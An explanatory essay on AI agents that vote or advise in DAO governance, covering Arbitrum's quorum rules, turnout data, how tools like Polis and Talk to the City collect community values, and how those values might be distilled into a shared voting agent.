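# AI delegates in DAO governance: learning, distilling and representing a community's values

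## DAOs, delegated votes and the kinds of AI delegate

An AI delegate is a software agent that votes, or recommends votes, for a person or group, based on values that people gave it or that it learned from them. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are an early place to try such agents. A DAO is a group that makes decisions by member vote, usually weighted by tokens, and often carries them out through code on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. DAOs suit these trials because they hold many votes, few members take part, and anyone can read the results.

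Members who hold governance tokens can vote on changes to the DAO's software and on spending from its treasury. They buy these tokens on a market or earn them by working for the DAO. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 large DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. They note that Wyoming, Vermont and the Cayman Islands let a DAO register as a legal entity, but that there is no widely accepted legal definition of a DAO.

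### One proposal, from forum to execution

ArbitrumDAO governs Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. In 2025 its quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part for a result to count, was becoming harder to reach. The DAO set quorum as a percentage of all tokens that their owners had not explicitly excluded from voting, including tokens nobody had registered to vote. That total grew every month as more tokens came out of lock-up, and the quorum rose with it, while the number of registered tokens stayed at roughly 320 to 360 million. *DVP-Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, a report on the DAO's forum, warned that the DAO would soon be unable to pass any change to its own code and proposed tying quorum to the registered tokens instead.

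The route from there to a decision appears in the Arbitrum Foundation's *The lifecycle and anatomy of an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal (AIP)*. A proposal starts with at least a week of discussion on the forum. Then comes a temperature check, a seven-day poll with no quorum, which only an address representing at least 500,000 tokens can open. (Both steps are optional, but the foundation recommends them.) Frisson, in *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, put this formula to the poll, and it passed:

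$$\text{quorum} = \min\{\text{ceiling},\ \max\{\alpha \times \text{DVP},\ \text{floor}\}\}$$

Delegated voting power (DVP) is the number of tokens that members have registered to vote. For a spending proposal, α is 40%, the floor is 100 million tokens and the ceiling is 300 million. In December 2025, members had registered 358 million tokens, which would make the quorum 143.2 million.

The binding vote takes place on the blockchain, and calling one requires an address representing at least a million tokens. Three days after submission, the software takes a snapshot of each member's voting power. Members then have 14 days to vote, or 16 if the proposal reaches quorum only in the last two days. A proposal passes if For votes outnumber Against votes and For and Abstain votes together reach quorum. Against votes don't count toward quorum because opponents could otherwise help a proposal pass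 by voting against it.

A change to the code then waits eight days so that people who dislike it can withdraw their funds. The approval takes about a week to reach Ethereum as a message, and the change executes three days later. The whole process takes at least 42 days from the start of the temperature check, and a Security Council can still veto the result. Spending from the treasury takes at least 27 days. The foundation's guide contradicts itself on whether a payment waits three days after the vote, but the total is 27 days only if it does. The guide now lists the new quorum as the rule in force.

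### Human delegates, and who actually votes

Nearly all DAOs weight votes by tokens, so a member with 5,000 tokens has 5,000 votes. Few people want to read every proposal, so most DAOs let a member delegate her votes to someone else. She keeps her tokens and can take the votes back at any time. In ArbitrumDAO, members also register by delegating, and a member who wants to cast her own votes delegates to herself. Most DAOs require a member to assign all her votes to a single delegate.

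Published turnout figures for DAOs run from about 1% to over 70%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the denominator. Some figures measure the share of eligible voters who take part. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites one study in which 1 to 2% of them took part in the latest votes, and others with an average of about 6.3%, against 70 to 80% in traditional corporations. Other figures measure the share of tokens voted, which depends on whether the total includes tokens that nobody registered. A second report on Arbitrum's forum, *Comparing Quorum Requirements across DAOs*, lists the votes cast in recent proposals at six DAOs as of December 2025, and the percentages below are calculated from its counts. Optimism is a network much like Arbitrum; Uniswap runs a token exchange, Aave a lending service, ENS a naming system and Lido a service for earning returns on locked tokens.

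| DAO | Votes cast, as a share of delegated tokens | Votes cast, as a share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum, spending and other ordinary proposals | 47–63% | 1.7–2.3% |
| Arbitrum, changes to code or constitution | 59–73% | 2.1–2.6% |
| Optimism | 55–74% | 0.9–1.2% |
| ENS | 33–40% | 1.3–1.6% |
| Uniswap | 10–23% | 2.3–5.2% |
| Aave, proposals with a 2% quorum | no registration | 3.6–5.9% |
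| Aave, proposals with a 6.25% quorum | no registration | 6.7–20% |
| Lido | no figure | 5.1–5.5% |

For comparison, the same report cites Tesla's most recent shareholder vote, in which holders voted about 2.7 billion of 3.2 billion outstanding shares, or 84%. The gap is very large, though the comparison overstates it slightly because a DAO's total supply includes tokens in its own treasury that normally cannot vote.

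Even insiders can misread these figures. A forum post with the same title as Frisson's proposal claimed that over 70% of Arbitrum's delegated tokens were active at times in 2025, while the next most active DAO reached close to 30%. But Optimism's turnout was 55 to 74% by the same measure. The writers seem to have mistaken Optimism's 30% quorum for its turnout.

Participation appears much higher in the SNS DAOs, which run on a blockchain called the Internet Computer. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) puts their average at about 64%. This is a share of the voting power of "neurons", accounts in which members have locked their tokens, so it should be compared with the first column of the table, not the second.

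Most of the missing votes in DAOs come from tokens that are not registered. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 36 require registration, and on average members had registered only 21% of outstanding tokens (those outside the treasury and free of lock-up) by September 2025. Many of the rest are held on exchanges or in lending services, which mostly cannot register them or face pressure not to. Binance, the largest exchange, registered its customers' Uniswap tokens in 2022 but backed down after an outcry. This limits how much AI delegates can raise turnout. An agent can spare a registered member the reading, but it cannot vote with tokens that its principal keeps on an exchange. Among registered tokens, turnout at Arbitrum was already rising, from 40–51% in early 2024 to 52–74% a year later.

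Voting power is also very concentrated. According to Pahari and colleagues, the ten largest holders have more than half of it in 39 of the 48 DAOs, and delegation often concentrates it further. They single out Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software and later ran one of the main experiments with AI delegates. Members there had registered about 8% of the tokens, and the ten largest voters' share was 19.5 percentage points higher when measured by delegated power than by direct votes. In about 40% of the DAOs with delegation, though, the difference was negligible because few people there delegate.

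Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, found that as of June 2025 it took 16 delegates to command half of all delegated votes in Uniswap, 13 in Compound (another lending service) and one in ENS. The ENS figure is hard to square with the turnout table, which shows that at most 1.6 million of ENS's 4 million delegated tokens were voted in any of the five most recent ballots. An address with half of the 4 million can hardly have voted. It may be dormant, or it may have lost its delegations in the second half of the year. Messias and Ide partly attribute the concentration to websites such as Tally, where members pick a delegate from a list that puts the most powerful first by default, so those at the top attract more votes whatever their views.

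In a reply to *DVP-Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, one member calculated that Arbitrum's 12 largest delegates could together reach the quorum for a spending proposal, and that the 22 largest could reach the quorum for a change to the code. The member warned that the new rule would cut these numbers to 7 and 13. However, those lower numbers are based on the rule's minimum quorums, which apply only when delegated tokens fall below 250 million for spending proposals and 300 million for code changes. At the time, 324 million tokens were delegated.

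### Shared delegates, personal delegates and matchmakers

An AI delegate fills the role that a human delegate would otherwise hold. The person or group it acts for is its principal. Its mandate defines what it may decide, for how long, and how the principal can withdraw that permission.

A personal delegate acts for one member. Some projects call it a digital twin, a steward or a sim, and both the NEAR blockchain project and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, have proposed versions of it. A shared delegate acts for a whole group, as in Gitcoin's experiment of spring 2025. DeepGov Bhutan, a prototype of June 2025, also represented a group, but it was a civic consultation tool, not a DAO. The difference between personal and shared delegates matters most when members disagree. One member's personal delegate can vote For while another's votes Against. A shared delegate has to settle the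 disagreement before the vote, either in its software or in the rules people wrote for it, unless it is built to split its votes.

A third use of AI in delegation is to help members choose and monitor human delegates. Droll, Kaushik and Messias, in *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*, propose a system that infers the values of human delegates from their past votes and forum posts, scores each one for a given member, and alerts her if the delegate she picked drifts away from those values or stops voting. The delegate is always a person. Matching can also be used with AI delegates, as in the project proposal *GG23 DeepGov* (2025), which includes a "compass" that matches a voter to one of several AI agents.

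### One grant request, four roles

How much an AI delegate decides depends on its role, and four are worth keeping apart. A summariser condenses proposals. A recommender says how to vote. A default voter votes unless its principal objects, and an autonomous voter votes alone. (Strictly, a summariser falls short of the definition of an AI delegate, since it neither votes nor advises on votes. It belongs in the set because a summary can easily settle a vote.)

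Suppose a group of developers asks ArbitrumDAO for 2 million tokens to run a year of grants. Dana, an invented member with 5,000 tokens, wants the DAO to pay for developer tools and is wary of large administrative budgets.

With a summariser, Dana gets a page on the request and the forum debate, makes up her mind and votes. She doesn't choose what goes on that page. Arbitrum, for instance, encourages proposers to include a section on conflicts of interest. If the summary leaves it out, she may never learn that the applicants would be paying themselves.

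A recommender also advises her to vote Against and gives reasons. She still casts the vote, and if she does nothing, her 5,000 votes go unused. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *DAO-AI*. It takes the web address of a proposal, gathers the text, the forum discussion, the voting history and market data, and has a language model pick one option and justify it. The designers instructed the model to choose whatever best serves the organisation's long-term growth, and the system has no way to detect whether Dana cares about something else.

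The default voter needs Dana's votes in advance, so she delegates them to the agent's address. When the ballot opens, she gets a message saying the agent will vote Against in ten days unless she objects. The agent decides and Dana can veto, much as in the "optimistic" votes some DAOs run, where a measure passes unless members strike it down. If she stays silent, the public record doesn't show whether she agreed or never opened the message. Her objection must arrive before the agent votes because, as *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) stresses, nobody can undo a finalised blockchain transaction.

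An autonomous voter sends Dana no message. She made her decisions months earlier, when she gave the agent its instructions and mandate. She can still withdraw her delegation, but Arbitrum fixes everyone's voting power in a snapshot before the ballot opens, so withdrawing once voting has started does not affect the vote on this grant. To stop the agent by withdrawing, she would have to notice the request in the three days between submission and snapshot. The same limit applies to the default voter, so her veto during the ballot works only if the agent's software acts on it.

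The same agent could instead be a shared delegate with 20 million tokens from several thousand members. If it summarises or recommends, little changes, since each member still votes. As a default voter, it needs a rule for objections, and the options differ widely: one member could block the vote, a majority could be needed to block it, or each objector could withdraw her own share. As an autonomous voter, it would supply 14% of the 143 million votes the grant needs for quorum, which would make it one of the DAO's largest delegates.

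Surveys of AI agents on blockchains use coarser or different scales. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels agents assistive, semi-automatic or automatic. Algithami sorts systems by their access to the chain, from read-only analysis through delegated execution to autonomous signing. Access is the right criterion for security, but it doesn't distinguish a default voter from an autonomous voter when both hold the same keys. That difference matters to Dana because only the default voter gives her a chance to say no.

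Many of the later projects draw on an essay Buterin published in February 2025, which used the slogan of AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. He proposes that people supply a small number of carefully considered judgements about what they want, and that AI systems make the many decisions needed to pursue it. He would prefer an open competition among many AI systems to a single one in charge. *GG23 DeepGov* names this as the framework for its agents. The slogan leaves the choice of role open, since a member who vetoes individual votes and one who writes a page of principles once a year could both claim to be steering. In either case, many decisions depend on a small amount of human input, which somebody has to collect.

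## How a community's values are collected

Members can supply this input as a preference about one proposal, a general value, or a judgement reached after discussion, and these can lead to different votes. Take Dana again and the request for 2 million of ArbitrumDAO's tokens. Her first reaction is to vote For, because she uses a tool the applicants built. But a quarter of the budget goes to administration, and an agent that knew only that she is generally wary of such costs would vote Against. She then spends a week on the forum and learns that most of that quarter pays for security reviews, which she doesn't mind, but also that two of the applicants could award grants to their own companies. She abstains and leaves the outcome to members who know the applicants better.

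A preference is a good guide to the vote it concerns, but an agent can infer almost nothing from it about the next one. A value applies to future votes too, but somebody has to decide how, and it can conflict with other values. Dana, for instance, also wants the DAO to pay for developer tools. A considered judgement draws on the most information, but reaching one takes a week of Dana's time, which delegation was supposed to save. In practice, a community can discuss only a few questions in depth and has to apply the results to many proposals.

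Discussion changes opinions, and the software used to collect a community's considered judgements may also partly shape them. MIT GOV/LAB, a governance research group, ran four pilots of the online platform deliberation.io. Preliminary results suggest that AI-assisted reasoning may move people toward moderate views, and that the order in which people see comments may affect how well represented they feel.

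### Polis: from short statements to a score

Polis is an open-source web application that collects votes on short statements and identifies groups of people who vote alike. Its developers explain the method in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). An organiser describes a topic and writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and answer agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but they can add their own for others to vote on, if the moderators allow it.

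The answers form a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where 1 means agree, −1 disagree and 0 pass. Most cells are empty. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations; the median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and about 33 votes per participant. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement and drops participants who voted on fewer than seven statements.

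The software then reduces the matrix to a map using principal components analysis, which finds the two directions in which participants' answers differ most and gives each participant a position along both. Someone who voted on few statements would land near the middle, because averages fill most of her row. Polis corrects for this by multiplying her distance from the center by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number she voted on. If she voted on 32 of 128 statements, the factor is 2.

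To find opinion groups, Polis places a few centre points on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. (For speed, it first bundles participants into 100 small clusters.) It tries this with two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. It doesn't test a single group, so it splits participants into at least two groups even if the community has no real division.

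Finally, Polis scores each statement *c* for what its makers call group-informed consensus:

$$\text{score}(c) = \prod_{g} \frac{\text{agreements}(g,c) + 1}{\text{votes}(g,c) + 2}$$

Each factor estimates the chance that a random member of group *g* agrees. The added 1 and 2 set that estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

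Suppose 50 members of a DAO vote on two statements. Statement A is "Most grants should go to developer tools", and statement B is "Every grant recipient should publish its spending". Polis sorts the members into a group of 40 and a group of 10.

| Statement | Agree, group of 40 | Agree, group of 10 | Agree, all 50 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 2 | 76% | 37/42 × 3/12 ≈ 0.22 |
| B | 28 | 7 | 70% | 29/42 × 8/12 ≈ 0.46 |

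A has the higher total, but B has a clearly higher score, as the Polis developers intended. *Group Informed Consensus*, a note from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if everybody else supports it.

The result depends heavily on how the software groups participants. If it had formed two groups of 25, with five of the ten dissenters in each, A would have had 19 agreements in both groups and scored 0.55. B, with 18 and 17, would have scored 0.47 and lost, although nobody changed a vote. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups in 112 real conversations from the final votes, it differed from the number Polis had reported in 42 of them. Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the grouping depends on the order in which votes arrived, and the data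 it exports are not enough to reconstruct it. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated groups are better, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no one right way to find them. A community that wants to give Polis results to a voting agent should probably recalculate the scores under several reasonable groupings and keep only the statements that score well in all of them.

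A high score can also be uninformative. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) points out that people may approve of a statement because they all take it for granted. "Arbitrum should be secure" would score very highly but help decide hardly any votes. Gelauff also cites some evidence against the method from participants, a randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by the one from Polis.

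### Broad listening, from Taiwan to Tokyo

Polis became the best-known tool for broad listening, the practice of collecting freely expressed opinions from many people and using software to group and summarise them. Work on it began in 2012, and it drew wider attention when Taiwan's Sunflower protest movement took it up in 2014 and 2015. According to Participedia, a catalogue of public participation projects, Polis's creators released its code in 2016 after requests from the Taiwanese government. Volunteers used Polis in vTaiwan, a platform for national consultations, to discuss online alcohol sales, the regulation of Uber and Airbnb, and other questions.

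In vTaiwan, Polis is one step in a longer process. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation in which Polis identified five opinion groups. The organisers used the online results to guide a face-to-face workshop, where moderators asked people from different groups to explain their reasoning. A DAO that runs only the online step collects its members' quick reactions rather than their considered judgements.

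Broad listening reached Japan partly through Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who promoted it in *Plurality*, a book written with the economist Glen Weyl. In December 2023 Tang presented a newer tool, Talk to the City, at an event in Seoul. Nishio (2024) recalls in a *Cybozu Labs Study Session Lecture Presentation* seeing it there and testing it the following May on 5,957 opinions that 2,013 people had submitted to a Japanese government consultation on AI and copyright. A week later Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old AI engineer, entered the race for governor of Tokyo as an independent.

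Anno invited the public to help write his platform. Tang recounts that older voters could phone a clone of his voice, while an avatar of him broadcast updates on YouTube around the clock. He lost to the incumbent, Yuriko Koike, but won more than 150,000 votes. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) consider this a remarkable result for a newcomer with essentially no resources. The vote count doesn't show how much of his support came from listening to voters and how much from the novelty of a candidate with a talking avatar. Koike's government later made him an adviser. *GG23 DeepGov* names his campaign as an inspiration and describes a plan to run Talk to the City on Gitcoin's forum.

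### What a language model does with open answers

Talk to the City collects free-text answers, so members can give their views in their own words instead of choosing agree or disagree. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card*, written by the tool's developers and updated in May 2024, describes the steps. An organiser uploads a spreadsheet of answers. A language model extracts the claims in each answer, sorts them into topics and subtopics, merges near-duplicates and writes summaries, with quotations that readers can open. It also suggests why groups of respondents disagree. The organiser can edit the instructions for every step, including how many topics to form and how readily to merge similar claims.

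A minority view can disappear at any of these steps. Suppose Dana writes, "Fund developer tools, but not through a committee that can pay itself." The model may extract "Fund developer tools" and drop the condition. Even if it keeps the condition, it may group her claim with dozens of unconditional endorsements and merge them. The final summary might then report broad support for funding developer tools, which is true but leaves out what Dana cared about. A voting agent that receives only the summary can't recover her condition, although a human reader can find it by opening the quotations.

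The developers acknowledge that up to 10% of extracted opinions repeat others or sit under the wrong topic. AI Objectives Institute's *Using AI to Give People a Voice* describes how formerly incarcerated people in Michigan reviewed a report on their own interviews and flagged claims that were inaccurate, misfiled or improper. The review found problems with 26 of the 529 claims (4.91%), and the team deleted 15 of them. These error rates are low, but they don't account for opinions the model missed. The card lists DAOs among the intended users but puts identity-validated voting outside the tool's scope, so a DAO that treated a report as a vote tally would be using the tool beyond its design.

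Written answers are often short, but a chatbot such as DeepGov Bhutan's Takin can ask for more. In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a trained but non-expert person or a small AI model. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got roughly 65% more text from students. However, only students in the AI group skipped questions.

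More text doesn't necessarily mean better answers. *AInterviewer* (2026), which presents the interviewing software and appears to describe the same experiment, reports that researchers rated the answers for specificity on a five-point scale, with averages of 3.8 for human interviewers and 3.5 for the AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real one. The model had only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so a stronger one might do better.

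*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them where follow-up questions matter little, and for sensitive topics on which people might give a human interviewer socially acceptable answers. They are less well suited to finding out how Dana weighs developer tools against administrative costs, because that depends on good follow-up questions.

### Whether summaries keep minority views

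*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports the largest of these tests. Researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion, then rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries from 18 language models.

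To study minorities, researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower for representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. On how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02. By comparison, the best and worst models differed by 0.07 in overall score. When software instead picked out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups differed by at most 0.002.

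So the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because a model did the scoring. The model's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, which is moderate, though much better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model. If the model misjudges unusual opinions more often than common ones, its errors could explain part of the gap.

A majority's reasons can be hard to identify, because language models mostly agree about who supports a proposal but often disagree about why. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept federal food benefits. Each model correctly identified support or opposition in 93 to 96% of a sample that the researchers had labelled. Each model also described the main argument of each comment in its own words. Even after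 software grouped similar wordings, all four models agreed on the main argument for only 1.4% of comments, and they gave three or four different arguments for 78%.

Some of those differences are trivial. For one comment from a convenience-store worker, the answers included "small store burden" and "small business impact". But the models' answers still differed when they had to choose from 17 categories that experts had written. Full agreement rose to 30%, and the models matched the human labels on the main argument only 41 to 70% of the time. Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed list hides disagreement without resolving it. This disagreement matters for an AI delegate, which needs people's reasons to judge a proposal they have never seen.

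Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, found that summaries of opinions became fairer when the instructions framed the opinions as frequencies, especially with larger models. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) proposes combining the underlying beliefs before any model writes the summary. It's less clear whether organisers also need to shuffle the input. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that models use long texts unevenly and can lose what is in the middle, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the order of opinions had no meaningful effect.

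Najera and colleagues prefer to run several models and have a person read the comments on which the models disagree. That is probably the safest option, but it saves little work. In their test, people would have had to read 70% of the comments with the fixed list and nearly all of them without it.

### Who answers, and to which statements

Even an accurate summary covers only the people who took part. People who follow a Polis link or post on a DAO's forum tend to be those who already care, but Talk to the City's developers assume that organisers can survey a representative sample. The usual remedy is stratified sampling, which divides a population by traits such as age or region and recruits from each part. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes Global Dialogues, a programme that used this method with over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries and asked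 for their views after they had encountered trade-offs and disagreement.

This costs money and gives the organisers more control. A reader objected in a comment under that article that the organisers decide which topics people discuss and who gets picked. A DAO faces a further obstacle because it has a list of addresses, not people. One person can own many addresses, and an exchange can hold tokens for thousands of customers at a single address. The DAO would also have to decide whether the sample should represent its members or their tokens, which could give very different answers when ten holders own most of the supply.

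The opening statements matter because they are all that the first participants see. Organisers in Gelauff's data wrote a median of 23. If no opening statement mentions conflicts of interest, Polis can't detect a split over them until a participant raises the subject, and about half of the organisers required approval before anyone could see a new statement. If organisers accept every statement, though, participants can't keep up. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements where few new ones got through, but only 15% in the more open conversations, which leaves many more missing votes for Polis to fill with averages. Organisers could also draft the opening statements from interviews or forum posts, but the statements would then repeat the summariser's mistakes.

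Polis shows some statements more often than others, favouring those that are new, popular or separate the groups. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes each, a statement everybody agreed with gets 121 times the weight of one everybody rejected, other things being equal. An opinion that is unpopular with its first few readers may therefore never reach the people who share it. A bug turned this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, so the weighting probably didn't affect Gitcoin's Polis poll of spring 2025, if that poll ran on the standard software.

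Members may also answer strategically once they know that their answers will guide an agent with 20 million votes. The consensus score is fairly easy to manipulate this way. In the example with groups of 40 and 10, if five of the seven people in the small group who agree with B switched to disagree, B's score would drop from 0.46 to 0.17, below A's, assuming the groups stay the same. Those five are a tenth of all participants. Fewer than five people could even do this, because Polis recognises participants by a browser cookie, and someone who clears it can vote again as a new person. For open answers, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* warns that malicious actors can use AI to generate misleading contributions in bulk.

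Organisers can require proof that each account belongs to a different person, but this deters some honest participants and is a poor fit for a DAO whose members use pseudonyms. Signing in with a crypto wallet is easier, but it proves only that someone controls an address. Neither method stops a real member from exaggerating her preferences. Asking her to divide a fixed budget among several goals would help, because overstating one goal would leave less for the others. But such questions take more thought than choosing "agree" or "disagree", and the median first visit to a Polis conversation lasts about four minutes.

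## Building one voting agent for a group

Before an agent can use a group's survey answers to vote on new proposals, somebody has to reduce them to a written rule or a model, a step called distillation. (In machine learning, the word also means training a small model on the outputs of a large one.) A group that wants a shared delegate has three main options. It can write down principles for a language model to follow, train a model on its own past choices, or let several models compete and keep the one that best matches a human jury.

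### Principles in the prompt

An agent constitution is a written list of principles that a language model must follow when it judges proposals. The simplest approach is to give it to the model in the prompt, along with each proposal. Nobody has to retrain the model, and a member who dislikes a principle can suggest a change to that sentence before the next vote.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a more thorough version. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution for an AI system. The participants agreed with Anthropic's in-house constitution on some points and had different preferences on others. Anthropic then trained a new model on the public version. A DAO could do this too, but it would have to retrain the model after every amendment.

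A constitution records what members said they value, in words they can check, but usually not how they would rank those values. In the invented poll of 50 members, a majority agreed that most grants should go to developer tools, and a majority agreed that every recipient should publish its spending, so both statements go into the constitution. If a team then asks for money to build a developer tool but refuses to publish its spending, the constitution supports a vote either way, and the language model makes a choice that the members never made. The document also leaves out the views of the eight people in the smaller group who didn't agree with the first statement.

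One remedy is to make the ranking explicit. Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, propose that a DAO break each decision into a question, a set of options and a list of criteria. The community gives each criterion a weight, and people or AI agents rate every option against it. In its simplest form, the score of an option *o* is

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_i w_i \, r_i(o)$$

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i* and *rᵢ(o)* is the option's rating on it.

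Suppose ArbitrumDAO's agent supports any grant that scores above 6 out of 10. It gives the request for 2 million tokens a 9 for developer tools, a 5 for administrative costs and a 2 for conflicts of interest. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the request scores 6.4 and the agent votes For. If the community lowers the weight for developer tools to 0.4 and raises the weight for conflicts of interest to 0.3, the score drops to 5.7 and the agent votes Against. I doubt many members have views precise enough to choose between those two sets of weights.

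The ratings would still be useful to the applicants, who could see that conflicts of interest had counted against them, whereas an ordinary vote gives them only a tally. Jansen and Verdot want DAOs to start with human ratings, then add agents that simulate different stakeholders while people keep the final say, and eventually let the agents decide. They leave empirical evaluation of this design for later.

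### Learning from past choices

A DAO can train a model on its members' public voting record instead of writing down principles. The model learns which features of a proposal tend to go with approval and uses them to evaluate new proposals. It can pick up habits that nobody would write in a constitution. For example, if a community praises small new teams in surveys but funds the same large ones each year, a model trained on its votes would also vote to fund the large ones.

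Such a model doesn't learn why people voted as they did. Jansen and Verdot point out that a rejected funding request may have failed because of its concept, plan, budget or timing, and the tally is the same in each case. The model also learns the preferences of whoever had the most voting power, which in most DAOs means the largest token holders and delegates. The designers could train on individual ballots and count each voter once, but that would still leave out the majority who never vote.

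Gitcoin ran a related test in the spring of 2025, before the 23rd round of its grants programme (GG23). According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, data scientists had 36 hours to predict how the round would divide $1.5 million among projects, and they submitted 11 models. The best had an error score of 0.016, against about 0.04 for random guessing, so part of the result was predictable before the round opened. But random guessing is a very weak baseline, and a tougher one would be a rule that gives every returning project the same share as last time. Live Bitcoin News reported that seven of the 11 teams explained their methods in full.

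Members can also produce training data on purpose, by comparing proposals two at a time. A common model gives every proposal a hidden score *s* and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If A's score is one point higher than B's, the model predicts that about 73% of members will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the members' answers. People usually find it easier to compare two projects than to put a number on one. But comparisons only rank proposals. They don't show whether any of them deserves money, so an agent that has to vote For or Against also needs a cut-off set some other way.

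### Deep Funding's competing models

Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) describes Deep Funding, a method that Buterin conceived for dividing money among open-source projects. The organisers first draw a graph of which software depends on which. Ethereum's graph has about 40,000 links. Anyone can then enter a model that weights every link by the share of credit one project owes another. Human jurors answer simple questions about a random sample, such as whether library A deserves more credit than library B. The organisers score the models against these answers and use the best one, or a blend of the best few, to divide the money across the whole graph.

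Suppose wallet software depends on three libraries, A, B and C. One model gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the credit, and another gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. Jurors compare two of the three pairs, preferring A to B and B to C. The first model matches both answers and the second matches only one, so the first model wins. Its weights then also apply to the thousands of links that no juror saw.

A small jury can check a very large graph this way. If jurors make 400 random comparisons and a model agrees with 80% of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points, whether the graph has 40,000 links or 4 million. But 400 comparisons include few rare cases. If 1% of the links involve security tools, jurors will see about four of them, so a model could be badly wrong about security tools and still win.

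Buterin put up $250,000 for the first round: $170,000 for the projects, $40,000 for the best model and $40,000 for open-source entries. Gitcoin lists several weaknesses. Counting code dependencies undervalues teaching, documentation and community work. Projects can create unnecessary dependencies to attract money, and a small or unrepresentative jury can bias the entire allocation. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a prediction-market design in which bots, models and traders bet on how a jury would value each piece of software.

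A DAO could adapt this to voting. Several agents would judge last year's proposals, a jury of members would study a random few of those proposals in depth, and the agent that agreed with the jury most often would vote on new ones. Of the three methods, this makes the best use of a small number of considered judgements. But members would lose some transparency, because if the winning agent were a complex model, they might not be able to find out why it had agreed with the jury. A DAO could partly avoid this by using the jury's judgements to choose among several written constitutions.

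### DeepGov's three politicians

DeepGov, the experiment that ran alongside GG23, used several constitutions. Its team called it a fork of Deep Funding and replaced the competing models with three characters and the jury with an election. Gitcoin co-founder Kevin Owocki supplied a $25,000 fund. The main round was much larger, with a matching pool of $1.2 million for open-source software and $95,278 in donations from 9,991 people between 2 and 16 April, according to Gitcoin's *GG23 Results & Recap* (2025).

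The team had already built agents that scored funding applications on another blockchain, Celo. In its work plan, *DeepGov GG23*, it cited complaints that human reviewers missed basic things as a reason for bringing the agents to Gitcoin.

The experiment began with a Polis survey that opened with ten questions. Participants submitted 15 more values and principles, and the team had accepted seven of them by the time it reported the first results in a second forum post, *DeepGov*. Participants broadly agreed that funding should favour projects that benefit the most people, demonstrate their results, and give something back to other public goods. They disagreed about whether cost-effectiveness should be the main criterion and whether immediate needs should come before long-term innovation. The project was about to hold an election, and the team was surprised that participants also disagreed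 about whether community participation in decisions should be a priority.

The team reported three opinion groups and matched each to an "AI politician":

| Character | Values | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, the Gitcoin Communist | Evidence, sustainability, equity, collective benefit | Bold, with rhetorical questions and a look based on Che Guevara |
| Luna, the Open-Source Capitalist | Impact, efficiency, innovation, merit | Direct, with metaphors from technology and crypto |
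| Panda, the Regenerator | Environmental balance, harmony, preservation | Calm, with metaphors from nature |

Each character had a constitution, rules for scoring projects and a section on ethical concerns. Luna's scoring rules covered total impact, efficiency and the ability to grow, and her ethics section focused on practical problems and market distortions. In the team's work plan, the software sends a language model general instructions, the character's specification, background on the round and the application itself for every application. The characters can therefore share one underlying model and differ only in their text, although the team wrote that it had "trained" the politicians on their constitutions.

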